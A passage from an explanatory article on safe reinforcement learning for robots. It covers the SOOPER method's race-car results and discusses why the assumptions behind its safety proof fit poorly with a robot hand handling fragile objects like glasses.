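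In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback policy with one set of physical properties and then changed those properties to imitate the reality gap. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the budget.

A small remote-controlled race car then used SOOPER to learn on a real track. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, choosing an action 60 times a second despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. Its fallback policy was trained in a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward, and the average safety penalty stayed within the set limit throughout. This is good evidence that a robot can improve on its simulated training without first going through a dangerous phase. However,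 the test covered only one car on one course, and avoiding tyres is easier than touching a glass safely with a robot hand.

### Does the guarantee survive contact?

The proof for SOOPER rests on assumptions that suit a car on a track better than a hand gripping an object.

One assumption behind safe exploration is that similar actions have similar results and costs, and that the engineers know a bound on how sharply these can change. Without this, a gentle push would reveal nothing about a firmer one. The assumption is harder to meet when the robot touches things. If a rigid cup has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, moving a finger from just touching the cup to 1 mm further in raises the force from 0 to 10 N. A bound loose enough to allow such a steep rise makes the robot extremely cautious everywhere else. When the cup breaks, the change is discontinuous, and no finite bound covers it.

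The proof also assumes that outcomes vary around the expected result in a bell curve of constant width. Wendl and colleagues say that a somewhat broader family of distributions would also work. But an object on the verge of slipping either stays in the hand or falls, and the average of those two outcomes describes neither. The outcome also varies much more in that situation than in a firm grip.

The most important assumption is that the world's true behaviour lies within the margins of the learned models. An ensemble of neural networks does not guarantee this, because all the networks may have learned from objects that never broke. They then barely disagree, so the penalty for disagreement disappears and the squeeze passes the check. Wendl and colleagues found their ensembles' uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, but they tested them on driving, balancing and walking-type control problems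 in which the same physics applies everywhere.

Making the robot more pessimistic does not fully solve this. The proof's weight on disagreement includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so even slight disagreement can use up the whole budget. A robot with a weight that large may hand over to the fallback almost all the time and learn very slowly. The extra caution also doesn't help where the models are wrong in the same way, because they don't disagree there and the penalty is zero.

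Finally, the fallback must be safe wherever it takes over. Formally, its expected future cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. For the car, braking or taking a longer route may be enough. But if a robot holding a wet glass above a table freezes, the glass may slip, and if it opens its fingers, the glass falls. A useful fallback would keep its grip and lower the glass slowly, so the robot must already know roughly how heavy and slippery the glass is.

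### What changes for fragile objects

A budget that only limits average damage is poorly suited to damage that can't be undone. Suppose a broken glass counts as 1 unit of damage and the budget is 0.01 units per trial. A robot could then break one glass in every hundred trials, or two a day at 200 trials a day, without violating the guarantee. Wendl and colleagues describe it as an open problem to set limits on particular dangerous states that hold with high probability in each case.

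The cost should therefore start before the damage does. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every moment it applies more than 5 N, it can learn from exceeding the limit before the glass breaks. This makes an abrupt event more like the tilting can. But the engineers have to choose the threshold without knowing the breaking force of each glass. If they set it for a thick tumbler, the robot may crack a thin champagne flute without incurring any cost.

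ActSafe and SOOPER also rely on separate trials, each of which begins from a normal starting position. Researchers can put a toy car back on its track after a crash, but they would have to replace a broken glass, and a robot working in a kitchen has nobody to reset the scene between trials. Learning without resets is the other problem that Wendl and colleagues leave open. For now, engineers can start with stand-ins, as Huang and colleagues did with their foam block, and let the robot handle real glass only once it rarely exceeds the force limit.

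Gentle tests take longer, but for some properties that is their only drawback. Repeated slow slides of the puck, for example, can replace a fast one. A robot with a fragile object can repeat light touches and small lifts until its estimate is good enough. But if a light touch never bends the object measurably, repeating it reveals little about stiffness. The robot then has to press harder, ask a person, or assume the object is as fragile as it could be.
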